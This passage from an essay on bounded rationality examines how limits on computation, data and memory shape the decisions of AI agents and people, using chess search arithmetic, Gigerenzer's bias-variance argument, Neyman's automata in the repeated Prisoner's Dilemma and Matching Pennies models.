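If ε = 0.01, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 at step 23, about 1 at step 45 and the full 10 at step 67. The agent can make such a large mistake because it gives little weight to the distant future. Losing everything from step 67 onwards reduces the total value at the first step by only 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, just under 0.01 and so within the agent's margin of error.

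Mistaken knowledge does less harm in this model. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, its loss is at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however long it runs, because it won't adopt a policy that scores worse on its nearly correct utility function. Tětek and colleagues found that the loss also stays bounded when the agent has slightly wrong beliefs about the world or discounts the future too heavily.

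These figures are for the worst case. The model assumes that the agent can rewrite itself completely and that nobody can correct it, and it limits the size of the agent's errors without accounting for their probability. An agent that makes random errors, with an operator who tests each change, may do much better. The loss also matters only to someone who cares more about the distant future than the agent does, because it never exceeds ε when measured with the agent's own discounting.

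Still, an agent may have a good reason to repair itself but do it badly. An agent that knew it was prone to error might be more cautious about changing itself, but it would have to use the same faulty reasoning to decide how cautious to be.

### Limits that move

*Semi-bounded Rationality* (2013), by the engineer Tshilidzi Marwala, argues that technology shifts the bounds on rational decisions. Better data analysis can correct some measurement errors, statistical methods can fill in some missing data, and a machine can replace a human brain that is subject to social and physical influences. His *Flexibly-bounded Rationality and Marginalization of Irrationality Theories for Decision Making* (2013) clarifies that the bounds expand but remain. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Theory* (2015) adds Moore's law, which it takes to mean that processing power is always increasing.

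Simon could have accepted most of this, since he separated the question of how to act within limits from the question of how to raise them. It is harder to say how far the limits move. A program can estimate an income missing from a loan application if the applicant's job and address are informative, but it can't estimate how a fair coin landed. A machine that replaces a person's judgement also makes errors of its own, such as choosing differently when the options are relabelled. The value of processing power depends on how quickly the problem grows.

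### What a thousand times the computing power buys

Simon, and later Russell and Subramanian, treated every real machine as bounded, however fast it is. In chess, for example, a typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead one more move by either player multiplies the number of lines a program must examine by about 35.

| Moves ahead | Every line | With ideal pruning |
|---|---|---|
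| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3.0 million |
| 10 | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 105 million |

A computer with 1,000 times the power can look about two moves further in the same time, because 35² = 1,225.

Pruning means skipping lines that can't affect the decision. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level, then sees that another move lets the opponent capture a queen and lose nothing in return. It can reject the second move without examining the opponent's other replies. If it always happens to examine the best moves first, it can look d moves ahead by examining only about 2 × 35^(d/2) lines, so 1,000 times the computing power lets it look about four moves further.

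If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold increase takes 20 years. Even Bostrom's factor of ten million would let a program look only four or five moves further ahead with full search, or about nine with ideal pruning.

This arithmetic assumes that the program considers every legal move unless it can prove the move irrelevant. A trained neural network can instead estimate which moves are worth examining and how good a position is. In matches DeepMind published in 2018, its program AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program that examined about 60 million. AlphaZero did much more calculation per position and took a lot of computation to train, so the saving in computation was less than a thousandfold.

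If a network narrows the choice to three moves in each position, looking 16 moves ahead means examining about 43 million lines instead of 5 × 10²⁴, and 1,000 times the computing power extends the search by about six moves instead of two. The work still grows exponentially, but much more slowly. The program is no longer guaranteed to find the best line, though. If the network has a 99% chance of keeping the best move at each position, independently of the others, it has only about an 85% chance of keeping the whole 16-move line.

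Learned heuristics therefore make the arithmetic a poor guide to how well machines will play. Chess programs beat every human without coming close to searching the whole game. But the heuristics don't make the programs perfectly rational, and they help only where there are patterns to learn. Someone trying to break a well-designed cipher by testing every key has no patterns to exploit, and 1,000 times the computing power would let them search keys only about ten bits longer.

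### Different limits, different mistakes

Griffiths is more interested in what people's limits explain than in whether machines have fewer limits. He starts from the facts that people live short lives, have only one brain each, and cannot copy the contents of one brain into another.

Dividing a problem into subgoals is one of the human habits that Griffiths attributes to limited computing power. A cook who wants dinner ready at eight might aim to finish the sauce by half past seven, because planning every movement until eight would be too much work. An agent with enough computing power could plan all the way to the end. Griffiths notes that Go experts have found some moves by AI systems alien because they couldn't see what goal the moves served. The systems chose those moves for a likely small advantage many moves later.

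He explains fast learning similarly. People who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger wouldn't have survived. But if an intelligent system could send everything it had learned to another copy, being eaten by a tiger might matter less. People can't do this, so they rely on language and teaching.

If Griffiths is right, machines with different limits should make different mistakes, and machines should resemble people more when they face similar limits. For example, he expects some resemblance when software has to learn a new user's habits quickly or works in a science with little data.

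Language models fit this prediction only partly. They learn from far more text than anyone could read, yet they share several human biases, probably in part because people wrote the text. A machine can therefore pick up habits that come from human limits it doesn't have. The models' unusual errors, such as choosing an option because of its label, fit the prediction better. Agents from different companies usually can't copy one another's internal states, so they must send messages, much as people do.

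In *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) emphasises what machines and people have in common. He compares AI engineers with evolution, while stressing that evolution has no purposes. Neither can give an agent a ready-made response to every situation, because there are too many. Giving the agent only its ultimate goal doesn't work either, because it would have to calculate how every possible action affects that goal. An animal that chose each mouthful by estimating its effect on the number of its descendants would starve before it finished calculating. Following hunger takes much less computation, and an engineer with a faster computer may still need to give an agent something similar.

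### When a simpler rule predicts better

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that ignoring information can improve a prediction, even when the information is free and easy to use. His argument relies on a standard result in statistics:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias here means how far the predictions are from the truth on average, not a cognitive bias. Variance is how much the predictions would change if the agent had seen a different sample of data. Noise is variation that nobody can predict.

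Suppose a baker opens a new shop that will sell an average of 12 cakes a day, with a standard deviation of 6, though she doesn't know this. She could predict future sales from the average of the first few days, which has no bias but a variance of 36 divided by the number of days. She could instead ignore these sales and always predict 10, the average in her other shops. That prediction has a bias of 2 and no variance. Or she could predict the number halfway between the two. The table shows the expected squared error of each rule, leaving out the noise in daily sales, which is the same for all three.

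| Days of sales | Average so far | Always 10 | Halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 3.25 |
| 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 36 | 1 | 4 | 1.25 |

With four days of data, the rule that ignores the new shop's sales beats the rule that averages only those sales. The two perform equally well with nine days of data, and by 36 days the averaging rule is clearly better.

A faster computer wouldn't change any of these numbers, because the baker is short of data, not computation. More computation could help her combine the two sources better. After four days, the best mixture gives the sales average a weight of about 31% and has an error of about 2.8. But to find that weight, she would need to know how much sales vary and how far the new shop differs from the others. Gigerenzer's argument is strongest when an agent can't know these quantities. It shows that a simple rule can beat a complicated one,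 but not that having less computing power is itself an advantage.

The example also suggests that machines should need simple rules less often than people do, because engineers can often collect more data. Griffiths observes that collecting more data has often worked better than trying to build the right assumptions into a system.

### Cooperation between players with small memories

Limited memory can help two selfish players cooperate. Suppose two players play the Prisoner's Dilemma 100 times. In each round, each gets 3 if neither betrays the other and 1 if both do. If only one betrays, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0.

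Betrayal in round 100 has no later consequences, so both players betray. Since this will happen whatever they do in round 99, they have no reason to cooperate then either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In every equilibrium of this game, the players betray each other in all 100 rounds. In experiments, however, people often cooperate some of the time.

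Abraham Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) explains how two entirely selfish players could cooperate. Each player chooses a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. The machine's current state determines its action, and the other player's action determines its next state. A machine that cooperates until the other player betrays it, then betrays forever, needs two states. A machine that cooperates for 99 rounds and then betrays needs about 100, because it has to count the rounds.

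If both players have fewer than 100 states, they can cooperate in every round by using the two-state machine. Neither player can count far enough to wait until round 100 to betray. Betraying in round 99 gains 1 but loses 2 in round 100, and betraying earlier is worse.

Neyman's theorem, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, also covers machines with enough states to count to the last round. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and each machine has between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium with payoffs within 1/k of those from full cooperation. Broadly, the players begin with a long coded exchange that each machine has to remember, which uses up states it would need for counting.

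*Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* extends the result to other two-player games. *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) finds near-complete cooperation when one of the machines is a perceptron, a very simple neural network.

Neyman notes that once the machines' number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds, only the original equilibria remain, so cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. For 100 rounds, 2¹⁰⁰ states (about 10³⁰) are enough to carry out any strategy, and 13 bytes of memory can hold that many. Counting to 100 takes only seven bits. The theorem proves that a limit can benefit both players, but memory limits this tight are unlikely to make today's AI agents cooperate.

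### Computing power against a rival

In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if they match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Neyman describes Elchanan Ben-Porath's proof that a large automaton can eventually win every round against a small one, but only if it is exponentially larger. Beating a 20-state machine this way takes on the order of a million states. A smaller size advantage gains almost nothing in the long run, because the weaker player can choose its sequence of moves at random.

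Li and Deng (2025), in *Will AI Trade?*, use the same game to argue that equal computing power can prevent agents from reaching an equilibrium. Each agent commits in advance to a pattern of moves that repeats forever. Its computing power is the length of the pattern, and it has to use the full length. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0.

If both patterns have the same length, one player averages ½ or less. That player could have chosen a pattern of the same length that won every round, gaining at least ½. So no equilibrium exists, however long the patterns are.

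Now suppose the lengths are 100 and 101. Over a full cycle, every move in one pattern meets every move in the other exactly once, so each pattern works like a random mixture of heads and tails. If player 1's pattern has 50 of each and player 2's has 50 heads and 51 tails, player 1 can gain only about 0.005 by switching to tails throughout, and player 2 can't gain at all. The possible gain shrinks towards zero as the patterns get longer.

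The stability disappears again if the agents may use shorter patterns than their power allows, because one of them can then always gain at least ⅓ by changing its pattern. The player with the longer pattern could always match the other's length and win every round. If it would gain less than ⅓ by doing so, it must already be winning more than ⅔ of the time, and the other player could gain more than ⅓ by reversing all its moves.

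Li and Deng use the word "trade" for this failure to settle, by analogy with a theorem that rational agents with the same prior beliefs shouldn't trade on private information. But nobody in their game buys or sells anything, so the game is a weak basis for their warnings about AI-driven markets. The result also depends on each agent committing to one fixed pattern. If two equally powerful agents chose every move by tossing a coin, neither could expect to do better than ½ by changing its strategy. Language models usually choose tokens with some randomness, so Li and Deng's model doesn't fit them well.

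How far an agent should reason can depend on how far its rivals do. The survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) describes agents that choose the best response to rivals who reason fewer steps ahead. Suppose each person in a large crowd picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If everyone is perfectly rational and knows that the others are too, everyone picks 0. But if the others average 50, the best choice is about 33, and an agent that picks 0 will probably lose. That agent has overestimated the others, and more computing power won't help unless it improves the agent's estimate of how they think. According to the survey, it is still unclear how these agents would behave against rivals who reason further than they do.

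### Standards that nobody can meet

Even if every finite machine falls short of perfect rationality, it doesn't follow that every machine is irrational. People usually think that "ought" implies "can", so they don't blame a bystander for failing to fly to a drowning swimmer.

Griffiths applied this idea to human reasoning in an essay for the website Edge. He suggested that some apparent irrationality may come from judging people by the standard of perfect rationality, and he preferred the standard of bounded optimality.

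Defenders of the ideal can reply that a standard may be correct even if nobody meets it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a witness who sees a child fall off a pier and freezes for a moment. She may have been unable to help freezing, but it would have been better to act at once. The encyclopedia also contrasts saying that a young child can't run a four-minute mile, which states a fact, with saying that she isn't an excellent runner, which applies a standard. Nobody thinks that standard is wrong just because small children can't meet it.

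"Irrational" is usually a harsher word than "not excellent", because it suggests that the agent should have done something differently. Nobody should call a woman irrational merely for missing a contradiction among her 140 beliefs, but she deserves criticism if someone shows it to her and she keeps all of them.

The details of the limit matter too. According to the encyclopedia, if people couldn't check even twelve beliefs at once, rationality might not require them to. The encyclopedia also questions whether an ideal agent reasons at all, since an agent that already has every answer may never need to infer anything.

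What an artificial agent can do depends partly on its operator. Suppose an agent gets a company's tax bill wrong. If it had a calculator but guessed, its own decision was at fault. If the operator allowed it too few tokens to read the accounts, even the best program might have failed, and the operator should have allowed more.
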